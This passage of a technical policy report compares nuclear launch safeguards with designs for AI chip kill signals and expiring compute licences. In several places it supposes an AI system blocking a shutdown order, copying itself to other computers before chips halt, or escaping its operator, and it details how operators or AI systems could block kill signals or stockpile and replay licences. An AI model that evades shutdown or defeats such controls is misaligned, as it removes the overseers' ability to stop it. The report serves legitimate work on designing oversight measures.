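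Later accounts mostly support Surikov. Daily Kos (2009) carries a description of duty officers using a checklist to confirm whether the switch was on, whether they had lost contact with the leadership, and whether there was evidence of nuclear strikes. According to the same description, Soviet planners drew up a version without the officers but dropped it as too risky. Beudot takes a middle position in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describing a system that could be automatic or semi-automatic depending on its setting.

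Part of the disagreement is over what "automated" means. RAND calls the Dead Hand automated, but defines this as allowing a launch without oversight or live commands from national leaders, which would include a launch decided by a crew in a bunker. Most likely, machines collected the evidence and relayed the orders while officers made the final decision. Nobody outside Russia can be sure, and it is unclear whether officers who had lost contact with everyone would have felt free to refuse.

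Perimeter may still be in use. Thompson told ABC News for *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action* that it was in place but on lower alert. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, has since said that it has been modernised, according to a translation in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized*. He did not make clear what had changed.

### Britain's sealed letters

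Britain relies on submarine commanders to follow written instructions if an attack destroys the government. One British submarine armed with nuclear missiles is always on patrol, and only the prime minister, or a deputy named in a crisis, can order it to fire. Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes the instructions in a "letter of last resort" to the commander of every such submarine. Forces News reports that each letter is kept unread in a safe inside another safe.

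Gower writes that before opening the letter, a commander who loses contact with Britain must complete a long and exhaustive series of checks to determine whether a devastating strike has happened. The details are secret. Like Perimeter, the procedure requires more than lost contact, but the commander interprets the evidence and no sensor triggers anything.

The submarines have no PALs. Gower attributes this to the last-resort policy, since a commander who can no longer hear from London must still be able to obey the letter. Each submarine therefore sails with everything it needs to launch. This protects "always" but somewhat weakens "never", because a code held in London can't prevent an unauthorised launch. Britain relies on its crews and procedures to prevent one. It also invests heavily in reliable communications. According to Gower, the system has never failed to deliver a test firing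 message in more than 50 years of patrols.

The letters can order retaliation, but the usual list of options also includes holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that the Ministry of Defence held no such list when a journalist requested it under freedom-of-information law. Gower argues that the letters deter an attacker whatever their contents, because the attacker cannot rule out an order to strike. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) suggests that the letters matter much less than people assume.

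A letter can also go out of date. Naval Gazing (2026) recounts that one submarine left port shortly before Tony Blair took office in 1997, so it carried a letter from his predecessor, John Major. Nobody could replace the letter until the submarine came home.

### What carries over to AI chips

The nuclear record does not support a single default for every weapon. The United States first ordered locks for weapons in Europe, where an ally might misuse them or an enemy might seize them. Until 1977, Minuteman crews could launch without an outside code. Britain put no locks on its submarines, which a thief could hardly reach and which might lose contact in the emergency they were built for. Each default fits the danger that seemed more likely.

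The same reasoning suggests treating the two parts of the example fleet differently. The 1,000 diverted chips are like weapons that an enemy has captured, so they should stop working unless they receive permission. The 99,000 chips in known data centres are more like missiles in home silos. But the authority doesn't know at the time of sale which chips a smuggler will divert, so it would need to build licence checks into chips before they are sold, probably choosing which chips by buyer or destination. Kennedy's order similarly covered weapons that had not yet left for Europe as well as those already there.

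The Minuteman panel is a warning that a lock does little if the people it is meant to restrain already hold the code. A similar problem would arise if an authority, worried about cable cuts, gave the known data centres month-long licences. Operators who refused an order to stop could then run for up to 30 days, or about 71 million chip-hours, without breaking any lock. Pressure to make such concessions would be constant, as it is in factories, where workers bypass safety devices that interrupt production.

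A related problem is that an instruction given in advance, like Major's letter, can't reflect what its author learns later. The same is true of a licence that has already reached a chip.

Perimeter's rule that silence needs supporting evidence would cause fewer false stops in chips, since a chip would stop only if it had lost contact and something else was wrong. But it is difficult to say what the second piece of evidence would be. The authority could instead arm the dead-man switch only during a crisis, as Soviet leaders were supposed to do with Perimeter, but the 600 diverted chips in the shielded hall would not receive the arming message.

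### Where the comparison fails

A PAL controls a single event, the use of a weapon, whereas a chip licence has to control computing that may continue for years. PAL codes also do not expire. A thief who obtained the code for a stolen bomb could still use it a year later unless somebody had changed it, but a smuggler who obtained a one-day licence for a stolen chip could run the chip only for that day.

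This difference also makes a licence more fragile. A weapon that loses contact with headquarters stays in storage, and a commander may not notice for weeks that the code could not have arrived. A licensed chip is already working when contact fails, so the failure interrupts its work. PAL codes may never be needed in war, but the 99,000 known chips would need new licences every day. The nuclear systems therefore offer almost no evidence about how often daily licences would stop chips by mistake.

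The other difference is how much harm a mistake can do. Gower notes that once a British missile has launched, nobody can redirect or destroy it. Advisers would therefore urge a prime minister who has any doubt to hold back the order until the last safe moment. A chip that stops by mistake can usually start again once a licence arrives. The owner loses computing time, and a hospital or power company that depended on the chip might suffer lasting harm, but a false stop does far less harm than a false launch. A dead-man switch may therefore be acceptable on a chip without a bunker crew to approve each stop, though such a switch would be reckless on a missile.

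For chips, failing to shut down when they should may be harder to undo than shutting down by mistake, since a dangerous AI system may have moved to other computers by the time the chips turn off.

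## How to build a kill signal for AI chips

To stop a chip that keeps running when it loses contact, the authority must get an order to it and find out whether the order arrived. The authority signs the order and sends it to the chip, a controller on the chip checks it, and the chip halts and sends back a signed reply. Any of these steps can fail, and most of the failures look the same to the authority because no reply comes.

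### Writing and signing the order

The authority has to know which chips to name before it signs anything. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists four things to establish first: where the incident comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to verify the result. An authority with its own kill signal already knows who controls the intervention. But if it can't tell which of the 99,000 known chips are running a dangerous system, it must still choose between stopping too many and too few.

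The order can be a short message that names the chips, gives the action and carries a number. Each chip stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number isn't higher. This protects against replay, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. Without the number, an operator could record one "resume" order and use it to undo every later stop.

The alternative is a nonce, which Petrie uses in the 2025 licence design. A nonce suits a licence because the owner wants the licence and will pass on the chip's nonce to get it. The owner has no reason to help deliver a kill signal. If a chip had to send out a nonce before it could accept a stop order, the owner could defeat the system by blocking outgoing messages. A counter is probably the better choice here because it lets the authority send an order to a chip it has never heard from.

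A counter can fail if the chip loses the number in a power cut or if the authority loses track of the last number it sent. If the authority restored its records from an old backup and sent order 40 to chips that had already accepted order 42, every chip would reject it.

Police and ambulance radios provide a working precedent. Under ETSI's *Terrestrial Trunked Radio (TETRA)*, a European standard, a network can disable a radio temporarily or permanently. The security part of the standard, *TS 100 392-7* (2022), describes a closely related operation, deleting encryption keys from a radio. The network sends the delete command to each radio individually, never to a group, and the radio should authenticate the network before it deletes anything. Individual orders to chips would also require little data, about 6.3 megabytes for 99,000 orders of 64 bytes each.

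### Getting the order to the chip

A shutdown order can travel over the data centre's main network, over a separate management network that technicians use when the main one fails, or by hand on a storage device. The main network is the easiest to set up and also the easiest for an operator, or an AI system inside the data centre, to block. Delivery by hand works when both networks are down, but it takes as long as the trip to the data centre, and someone there has to let the courier in.

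A second network may fail along with the first. On 4 October 2021, commands that Facebook's engineers issued during routine maintenance cut the links between the company's data centres. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk from Facebook's parent company, Meta. Facebook (2021) said that its main and management networks were both down, along with many of the internal tools it would have used to investigate. It sent engineers to the data centres, but security measures slowed them down, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

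If the 99,000 known chips had been behind Facebook's network, a kill signal sent at the start of the outage would have left them running for about six hours, or 594,000 chip-hours. Facebook owned the buildings and wanted its engineers to get in, so an outside authority dealing with a reluctant operator would probably wait longer. A backup route is therefore much less useful if it shares routers, software or passwords with the main one.

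Each chip should receive a daily status request over every route, including the backup. This request does the same job as the test current in an industrial shutdown circuit. ETSI specifies a similar request that lets a network check which keys a radio holds without changing them.

### Checking the order and halting

The designer can put the check in the firmware of an existing controller on the chip or in a new circuit. Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), and Nvidia's recent ones contain several small controllers that might be able to run the check. Researchers at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, mapped some of them, including a security processor that starts the chip's main controller, the GPU System Processor (GSP), in a trusted state. Much of the design is proprietary, so the researchers had to infer parts of it from patents and from how the software and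 the chip interact. An authority that relied on these controllers would need Nvidia's help to understand how they work.

A kill signal that uses an existing controller is also subject to that controller's faults. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The GSP was the most failure-prone hardware component. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU in an error state, and recovery required restarting the whole server, which took 23 hours in one case. A GPU in that state is probably not computing, but it can't respond to a stop command either. A separate circuit might avoid this problem, but only in future chips.

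Once the check succeeds, the chip has to stop and stay stopped. If it records the halt only in ordinary memory, an operator can undo the halt by switching the power off and on. The chip needs to record the halt in storage that survives a power cut and read that record at every startup, before any computing begins.

The designer must also decide whether a halt is reversible. Ansari describes a proposal for chips that permanently disable themselves by blowing microscopic fuses when they detect a physical break-in. That may be reasonable after a break-in, but if ordinary stop orders worked the same way, one mistaken order could destroy 99,000 chips. For those orders, it seems much better for each chip to store a record of the halt that a later signed "resume" order can clear. However, a faulty chip might lose the record, restart and run normally, and the authority would find out only by checking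 again.

### What the chip sends back

A useful reply names the chip, repeats the order number and gives the chip's state, signed with a key that only that chip holds. Repeating the number stops an operator from answering order 42 with a recording of the reply to order 41. A reply sent on receipt shows only that the order arrived, so the chip should sign after it has halted, and the controller needs power after the rest of the chip has stopped.

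In the TETRA procedure, a radio lists the keys it deleted, and reports zero if it didn't have the key it was told to delete. If a network that the radio is only visiting tries to delete another network's keys, the radio refuses and gives the reason. Chips could likewise reply "halted", "already halted" or "rejected, number too low". The authority with the old backup would then learn of its mistake from the replies. If the chips ignored bad orders without replying, it would see 99,000 silent chips and might suspect deliberate resistance.

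A correct reply shows only that the controller received the order and signed an answer. If someone has cut the connection between the controller and the computing cores, the cores may still be running, and the building's electricity meter would be better evidence of a shutdown than the signature.

A missing reply is harder to interpret, because it is compatible with three quite different situations.

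| Situation | Is the chip running? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopped**: the chip halted and its reply got lost, or it had already broken down | No | Its power use, or a status request over another route |
| **Cut off**: the order never arrived | Probably | Whether its neighbours are silent too, or an order delivered by hand |
| **Hidden**: the operator is blocking messages or has moved the chip | Probably | An inspection |

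Sending the order again helps when a message was lost by chance, but the authority still can't tell a lost order from a lost reply. Computer scientists call this the Two Generals' Problem. No number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

### Ninety-nine silent chips

Suppose the authority orders the whole example fleet to stop, and 99.9% of the 99,000 known chips reply that they have halted. The 99 silent chips might all be broken, or they might all still be running and doing 2,376 chip-hours of work a day.

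The Delta data suggest that a 99.9% response rate would be surprisingly good. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 495 of the 99,000 chips would be out of service at any moment, five times as many as fail to reply in the example. Delta is one university system, so a large commercial operator may do better, and some out-of-service servers might contain chips that can still reply. But if faults were this common, 50 chips hidden by an operator would be hard to pick out among 495 broken ones.

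The authority can narrow the search if it kept records beforehand. If 90 of the 99 had already failed to answer the previous day's status request, and the operator has repair records for them, inspectors need to look for only nine. The location and timing of the silence also help. Eight silent chips in one server probably share a fault, but inspectors should visit a building where every chip goes silent a minute before the order arrives.

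These figures leave out the 1,000 diverted chips. In the worst case, none of them is online, so they never receive the order. The authority wasn't expecting replies from them, so they aren't counted among the 99 silent chips. They keep running for 24,000 chip-hours a day, about ten times as much as the silent chips could. An official's report that 99.9% of chips have stopped would therefore cover only the known fleet. Across all 100,000 chips, 1,099 are unaccounted for.

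Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, write that authorities must know where AI hardware is in order to inspect it or shut it down. This is true of shutdown by kill signal, but an expiring licence can stop a chip that nobody can find. They rate tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors as "high" in technological readiness, meaning that there are no technical hurdles. They rate tracking through features built into the chips as "low", meaning that there are not even working prototypes. They expect tracking to get harder the longer governments wait. An authority that plans to rely on kill signals should therefore probably start with sales records.

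### A kill switch in a Princeton thesis

The most concrete public design for a chip-level kill signal appears to be the one in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis from April 2026 (Forzani, 2026). Forzani worries that a capable AI model might get around software safeguards because they run in the same layer as the model. The design therefore puts the switch in the GPU's circuitry, with no software interface for disabling it.

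A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte trigger. The trigger is encrypted with ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard scheme that also attaches a tag only a holder of the secret key can compute. A small module taps the connection the GPU uses to write data to memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the AI model can see. When the trigger crosses this connection, the module checks the tag using a key stored on the chip, checks the message against a replay counter, and then disables or slows computation.

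Forzani wrote the design in RTL (register-transfer level, a circuit description that engineers use to make chips) for two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, both far simpler than a commercial AI chip. In tests, the module authenticated genuine triggers, rejected replayed ones and toggled correctly. Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, and the cryptographic module would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

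Those results are good evidence that the circuit can be small and fast, but weaker evidence of how well it would work in a real AI chip, since nobody has manufactured the module or attacked a physical copy. Ansari's rating of built-in off-switches as "requires R&D" still looks fair.

Delivery was the less successful part of the thesis. An operator or AI system that recognised the trigger could block it, so Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences. The sentences carry the 64 bytes in their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent meaning, and recovering the bytes takes a full run of such a model. Forzani found that the sentences were odd enough to be picked out by a statistical test of how predictable a text is, and that the decoding program ran in a visibly different way from normal use of a model. An adversary who knew what to look for could probably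 filter out the messages, so the problem of blocked kill signals remains.

The design would need more thought before anyone used it across a fleet, because the monitor and the chip share one secret key. In Petrie's design, the chip holds only a public key. If many chips held the same secret, someone who extracted it from one could forge orders to the rest. Giving each chip its own key limits the damage, but the authority then has to store 99,000 secrets.

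If each valid trigger toggles the chip on or off, an authority that gets no reply and sends a fresh trigger might switch a halted chip back on. It could safely resend the identical message, since the replay counter would reject a duplicate, but separate "stop" and "resume" orders would remove the risk.

### What a kill signal does well

A kill signal's first advantage is speed. At 1,410 MHz, the clock speed of Nvidia's A100 GPU, Forzani's 1,376 cycles take about one millionth of a second. On a working network, almost all the delay would come from people deciding what to do. With one-day licences, chips could keep running for up to 24 hours after the decision.

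The authority could also send a kill signal selectively, to stop only one server or one customer's chips. Declining to renew particular licences is just as precise, but takes effect only when those licences run out. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a broader shutdown causes more collateral damage, but may be needed to stop an AI agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

The order might also slow a chip without stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran the main calculations of large language models. These models read the prompt in one phase and write the answer in the next. Cutting the chip's shared cache (a store of recently used data) to an eighth of its size slowed the reading phase by 80% and the writing phase by only 3%. Making the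 cache eight times slower to respond had nearly the opposite effect. An authority would therefore need at least two controls to slow both phases.

Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models. The memory controls slowed these much less, except for a physics simulation that slowed considerably when they restricted another kind of on-chip memory. Malek had already built and tested a circuit for that restriction in another Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch* (2026). Disabling computing cores, the more obvious approach, slowed nearly everything. The controls switch in a single clock cycle, but the slowest took about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect. That is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed, so the paper's figure of roughly 50 milliseconds is probably an error.

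Slowing chips could give people time to investigate an ambiguous alarm. In a real emergency it is a poor substitute for stopping them, because 99,000 chips at 20% speed still do as much work as 19,800 at full speed. The results also come from a simulator, and Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, which is a strong assumption when the owner has a laboratory.

The third advantage of a kill signal is that it doesn't interfere with normal operation, as the severed cable example showed. For the 99,000 known chips, which the authority wants running almost every day, this is the strongest argument for the design.

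Nvidia nevertheless opposes kill switches in its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that they create single points of failure, and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, since foreign customers may not buy chips that Washington can turn off. But the technical point is sound, as the case of a captured authority showed. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states would refuse to let a single authority hold so much power over their computing. That objection applies at least as strongly to licences.

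## How to build an expiring licence for AI chips

An authority that uses expiring licences doesn't have to deliver a stop order. The hard part is enforcing the licence inside the chip, which has to check that each licence is genuine and unused, measure how much of it remains, and halt when nothing is left. The chip has to do this while in the possession of an owner who may want it to keep running.

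Petrie has published two designs in enough detail to follow step by step. The 2024 design changes the firmware of existing chips, and the 2025 design adds new circuits to future ones. Nobody appears to have published a working version of either, so their sizes and timetables are estimates.

### The firmware design

In the 2024 design, a licence is a small file containing the ID of the chip it is for, a licence number, and the number of clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file so that the chip can detect a forgery.

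Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it would last about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. A one-day licence at that speed would allow about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ cycles. An A100 running at 1,410 MHz would take 8.2 days to use up the 10¹⁵ cycles, so an authority that wanted licences to last equally long would have to set a different cycle count for each type of chip.

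The chip handles a licence in six steps:

1. **Start-up.** The chip checks that its firmware carries the chipmaker's signature. This check, called secure boot, stops the owner from loading firmware that leaves out the licence rules.
2. **Search.** The chip looks for a licence in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
3. **Checks.** The chip ID must match, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before. The allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
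4. **Recording.** The chip writes the licence number into secure memory and then adds the allowance to its usage meter.
5. **Running.** The meter counts down as the clock ticks.
6. **Halting.** At zero, the chip stops and searches for another licence. If it finds none, it sends an error message requesting one and does no computing until a valid licence arrives.

The chip has to record the licence number before it adds the allowance. Otherwise, an owner could block the recording and load the same licence again. Each new number also has to be larger than the last one used, as in Petrie's rule. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects only lower numbers, which would let the owner load the newest licence repeatedly, because its number would equal the last one used.

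Petrie chose clock cycles partly because they are the closest simple measure of how long somebody has used a chip and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably also has several clocks, so it could compare them to detect interference with one. The design only needs to turn chips on or off, so it doesn't need a finer measure.

Petrie thinks the regulator should decide who gets a licence, because a chipmaker might approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. The chipmaker could still distribute the signed licences from its existing servers. This arrangement gives limited protection, because the chipmaker signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. It could release new firmware with a different key or no licence check.

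### What existing chips would need

The firmware design depends on features that Petrie describes as relatively common. The chip must verify its firmware and have rollback protection, which stops the owner from reinstalling an older version. It also needs some non-volatile memory that the owner can't rewrite, to store the chip's ID and a record of the licences it has used.

Petrie concludes that Nvidia's H100 has all of these, based on an Nvidia product brief which says that a separate security device checks the firmware before the GPU starts and provides rollback protection. Rollback protection requires a record of the oldest acceptable firmware version, so the H100 must have some memory that is hard to alter. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much of that memory is free.

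The amount matters because chips often keep such records in eFuses, tiny fuses that can blow only once. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If 100 were free and each licence blew one fuse, a chip with a five-year life could accept only 100 licences, or one every 18 days. One-day licences would use up the fuses in just over three months. Restarts make the shortage worse because each one wipes the remaining allowance, so the chip has to use another licence. A chip that restarted every month and needed two licences between restarts would use 120 in five years.

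Petrie proposes an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. Whenever the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, which the owner sends to the regulator. The regulator signs the request, and the chip then runs for a set number of operations before it makes a new request. An old reply doesn't match a new request, so the chip doesn't need to store a record of used licences. Daily licences on existing chips would probably have to work this way.

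Chips already in use would also need the update, which their owners would have to install. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to do so, or could make export approval for future purchases easier for those who do. Chipmakers could make the update a condition of the warranty. An owner could then prove that a chip had the update by using attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its state with a key that only it holds.

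None of these incentives would persuade a smuggler to install the update. If the 1,000 diverted chips in the example fleet left their lawful buyers before the update came out, they would keep running the old firmware without a licence. A retrofit would therefore help mainly with chips whose owners cooperate now but might later refuse, or might have the chips stolen.

Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months. Petrie based this on a comparison with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some GPUs in 2021. Those limits had to distinguish mining from other work, which a licence check does not need to do. Petrie warned that the estimate was rough because the details of the chips are not public. More than two years later, nobody appears to have demonstrated the firmware, but this is weak evidence that it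 is hard to build, since no chipmaker is publicly known to have tried.

### The embedded design

The firmware design does the whole check in one place, so an attacker has only one thing to defeat. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across thousands of security blocks inside the chip. Each block controls a small piece of logic that the chip can't work without, such as a circuit that adds numbers. The simplest example in the paper is a switch that sends a packet of data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1.

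Every block goes through the same cycle on its own:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the logic it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number, using electrical noise in a small loop of logic gates.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authority.
4. The authority signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
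5. The block checks that the licence answers its own nonce and that the signature matches a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If both checks succeed, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts its logic.

These licences don't need a chip ID or a licence number, because the nonce serves as both. The fallback in the 2024 paper used the same principle for the whole chip. Petrie suggests that one of the small controllers on Nvidia's chips could carry the messages. It wouldn't have to be trustworthy, since a block accepts nothing without a valid signature.

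The blocks would be small. Other researchers have built circuits for this kind of signature with about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, and a thousand would need 0.05%. The transistor count is convincing, but it is a less convincing measure of cost because it leaves out the wiring and the logic that collects nonces. Petrie also acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

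The nonces also have to be different every time, since a repeated nonce would let an owner reuse an old licence. A footnote in the paper works out how many licences the authority might ever issue:

1,000 blocks per chip × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences per block per day × 365 days × 5 years = 3.65 trillion

The paper gives the total as 36 trillion nonces, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, but the correct figure is 3.65 trillion. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit numbers, so the chance that a new nonce matches one of 3.65 trillion earlier ones is about 10⁻²⁶, not the paper's 10⁻²⁵. The error doesn't affect Petrie's conclusion that this kind of reuse is negligible. Even the chance that any two of the 3.65 trillion nonces match is only about 2 in 100 trillion.

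This assumes that the numbers are truly random. If a faulty generator could produce only a trillion different numbers, repeats would be common. Petrie proposes adding some blocks that instead build the nonce from a permanent block ID and a counter. The counter would blow one fuse per licence, and about 2,000 fuses would cover five years of daily licences. Other blocks could share a secret key with the authority. A third type could use no cryptography and check the licence against a long secret stored in the block. Its licences would need to last longer, perhaps a month, because each one reveals part of the secret.

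A chip with thousands of blocks also needs thousands of messages at each renewal. A 128-bit nonce takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes. The paper's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks each, the 99,000 known chips in the example fleet would send out about 16 gigabytes per renewal. At 64 bytes per signature, a common size, about 63 gigabytes would come back. A portable drive could hold that, but with daily renewals the authority would have to sign 990 million licences a day.

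If licences reached only some of the blocks, the others would stay shut, and the chip might produce wrong answers instead of stopping cleanly. Petrie notes that a fault in any one part makes the whole computation faulty. A designer would therefore probably want the chip to confirm that every block had an allowance before it started any work.

### Counting work or counting time

O'Gara and colleagues reproduce a RAND list of quantities that a chip could meter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a firmware licence that allows a fixed amount of either clock time or FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI models). The choice matters most for a chip that isn't busy, because an idle chip uses up clock time but few FLOP.

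| What the meter counts | What uses up the licence | What happens while the chip is idle |
|---|---|---|
| **Clock cycles** | Any time the clock is ticking | The licence runs down, more slowly if the clock slows to save power |
| **Arithmetic operations** | Calculations | Nothing |
| **Data moved to and from memory** | Loading a model or its training data | Almost nothing |
| **Data moved between chips** | Spreading a model over several chips | Nothing, and a chip working alone uses up little or none |
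| **Energy** | Any use of power | The licence runs down slowly |
| **Calendar time** | The passing of time | The licence runs down at full speed |

A licence measured in work has no calendar deadline. Suppose a chip receives an allowance on 1 January for 163 hours (6.8 days) of continuous work, and the authority then refuses to renew it. The chip stops on 7 January if it works all day, but can keep working until mid-June if its owner leaves it switched on and uses it for only an hour a day. Petrie's 2025 design has this property because each block counts operations. The 2024 design might have it too, to the extent that the clock slows or stops while the chip is idle.

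One-day licences would still limit 1,000 stolen chips to 24,000 chip-hours of work, as in the earlier example, but the thieves could choose when to use them. That matters little if the authority wants to prevent a long training run, which needs a great deal of computing, but it matters more if every chip must be off by a certain day. The chips in the example fleet stop at six in the morning only if they have run at full capacity since the last licence, or if the licence also has an expiry date.

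A chip needs a way to track the date to enforce an expiry date, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock. The licence could then expire on a set day, and the authority could also set a last day for activating it. The clock would need its own battery to keep running while the chip was off, and it would have to withstand an owner's attempts to slow it down. Counting clock cycles instead avoids these problems, which is probably a good reason to start with that method.

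### Licences saved for later

An owner who expects the authority to stop issuing licences can collect them early and save them. The firmware design is quite vulnerable to this because a saved licence stays valid as long as its number is higher than the last one the chip used, and the authority cannot cancel it. Ten of Petrie's example licences would keep a chip running for 68 days after the authority stopped issuing new ones. For 1,000 chips with ten licences each, that is about 1.6 million chip-hours.

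Petrie's remedy is attestation. Before issuing another licence, the regulator could require a signed report from the chip showing that it had used the previous ones. If the regulator allowed no more than two unused licences per chip, a chip that had just loaded a third could work non-stop for about 20 days after a cut-off. Some stock would remain because Petrie also wants chips to store several licences, so that lawful users don't have to stop work between licences.

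In the embedded design, an owner can't collect licences for nonces that the blocks haven't yet generated. But an owner might load each licence straight away and let the allowance build up inside the chip, since Petrie's description sets no upper limit. A designer could limit this by capping the allowance in each block. The authority could also look for owners who request more licences than their chips could use.

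The authority would have to count licences by owner, because a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that generated it. If an owner had 100 chips and the authority wanted to stop ten of them, it could sign fewer licences, but the owner could choose which chips went without. The version that builds the nonce from a block ID avoids this problem. The authority could match each ID to a chip and refuse licences for the chips it wanted to stop, and a licence signed for one block would not work in another.

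### Allowances lost when the power goes off

In both designs, a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. Petrie did this for security. To keep the allowance through a power loss, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not. Otherwise the owner could copy the memory while the allowance was full, use up the allowance, and then restore the copy.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. A chip could use one to record how much work it had done. Writing to flash memory after every operation would be too slow and would wear the memory out, so the chip might save the count once an hour. An owner could then cut the power after 59 minutes, before the count was saved, and repeat this to keep the chip's work from being recorded.

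O'Gara and colleagues offer two ways to close this gap. A small capacitor could store enough energy for the chip to save the count as the power fails, or the chip could add a fixed amount to the count every time it starts. If that amount were an hour's worth of work, an honest owner would lose at most an hour per restart. Under Petrie's rule, a chip that restarts one day into the example licence loses 5.8 days.

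Losing a licence matters little when the owner can reach the authority and request another. It matters more when the network is also down. A chip with the firmware design could then use a spare licence from its memory, but a chip with the embedded design would have to wait for the authority to answer its new nonces. Saved licences therefore help a hospital keep its chips running through a storm, but they also help a smuggler keep using chips after a cut-off.

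### Renewal without a network

Some owners keep their chips off every outside network, a practice called air-gapping. Both designs allow for this, but the embedded design makes more work for the owner.

With the firmware design, the owner reads the ID numbers off the chips once and sends them to the regulator. The licences don't depend on a fresh message from the chip, so the regulator can prepare several licences in advance and the owner can bring them to the chips on a drive. The chips don't have to send anything back unless the regulator also wants reports on which licences they have used.

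With the embedded design, every renewal requires a round trip to the authority. If a courier takes two days each way and the licences last five days, the owner has to collect the next nonces within a day of loading the current licences, and a delay of more than a day on the journey stops the chips. It may also be hard to persuade a secure site to let the nonces out. Petrie acknowledges that the outgoing data might raise fears of leaks, and random numbers are especially awkward because a guard can't easily tell them from encrypted secrets.

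*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests that the authority could renew a licence only in return for reports about a chip's activity or location, or evidence that the chip has stayed within agreed limits. Each additional requirement increases how much information an isolated site has to send out.

### How much independent support the designs have

O'Gara and colleagues treat licensing more broadly than Petrie does. They divide it into licences, meters and "throttling actions", which limit the chip when it has no valid licence. A throttling action might cut off only one ability, such as moving data to memory. They also suggest metering several quantities at once, so that tampering with one meter would create a mismatch with the others.

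Their paper grew out of a workshop in August 2024 and leaves several basic questions open, including which quantities to meter, how much work one licence should allow, whether existing secure-boot technology is strong enough, and how hundreds of thousands of chips could check licences efficiently. They also point out that users can reset the performance counters already on AI chips, while a licence needs a meter that users can't reset. This weakens the case for a quick firmware version, because a chip that can count its clock cycles doesn't necessarily count them securely.

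Petrie is one of the paper's authors, and its account of attacks on licences follows the 2024 design, so it is not an independent check on Petrie's work. The one-year estimate has also spread without new evidence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says that firmware licensing could be ready "within a year", but cites Petrie for this. It does add its own judgement that the firmware version would have low resistance to tampering.

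### Prototypes and tests from 2025 and 2026

Forzani's recent prototype of a kill-signal circuit has the authentication and replay protection that an expiring licence also needs, but it doesn't count down an allowance or shut the chip down when messages stop arriving. It uses a shared secret key, so its size and speed figures don't apply to the signature checks in Petrie's main design.

*5G CATS* (2026), which proposes using radio checks to stop trafficked chips, contains the closest recent design to an expiring licence. The chip has to answer a series of challenges within a time limit, and it receives a signed lease with an expiry for each correct answer. A circuit lets the chip compute only while it holds a current lease, so it halts when the lease expires and resumes after the next successful check. A timer in the chip's package ensures that cutting the radio link also stops the computing.

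The leases replaced a harsher rule in an earlier system, PowerCATS. After a failed check, the device's protected memory overwrote a key the device needed to start, so the device could never start again. Radio checks sometimes fail by chance. If a compliant chip failed one check in 1,000, the old rule would permanently disable it after an average of 1,000 checks. With a lease, the same failure only pauses the chip. This is a good reason to make any licence failure reversible, whether or not the licence relies on radio checks. *5G CATS* leaves the length of a lease to whoever deploys the system.

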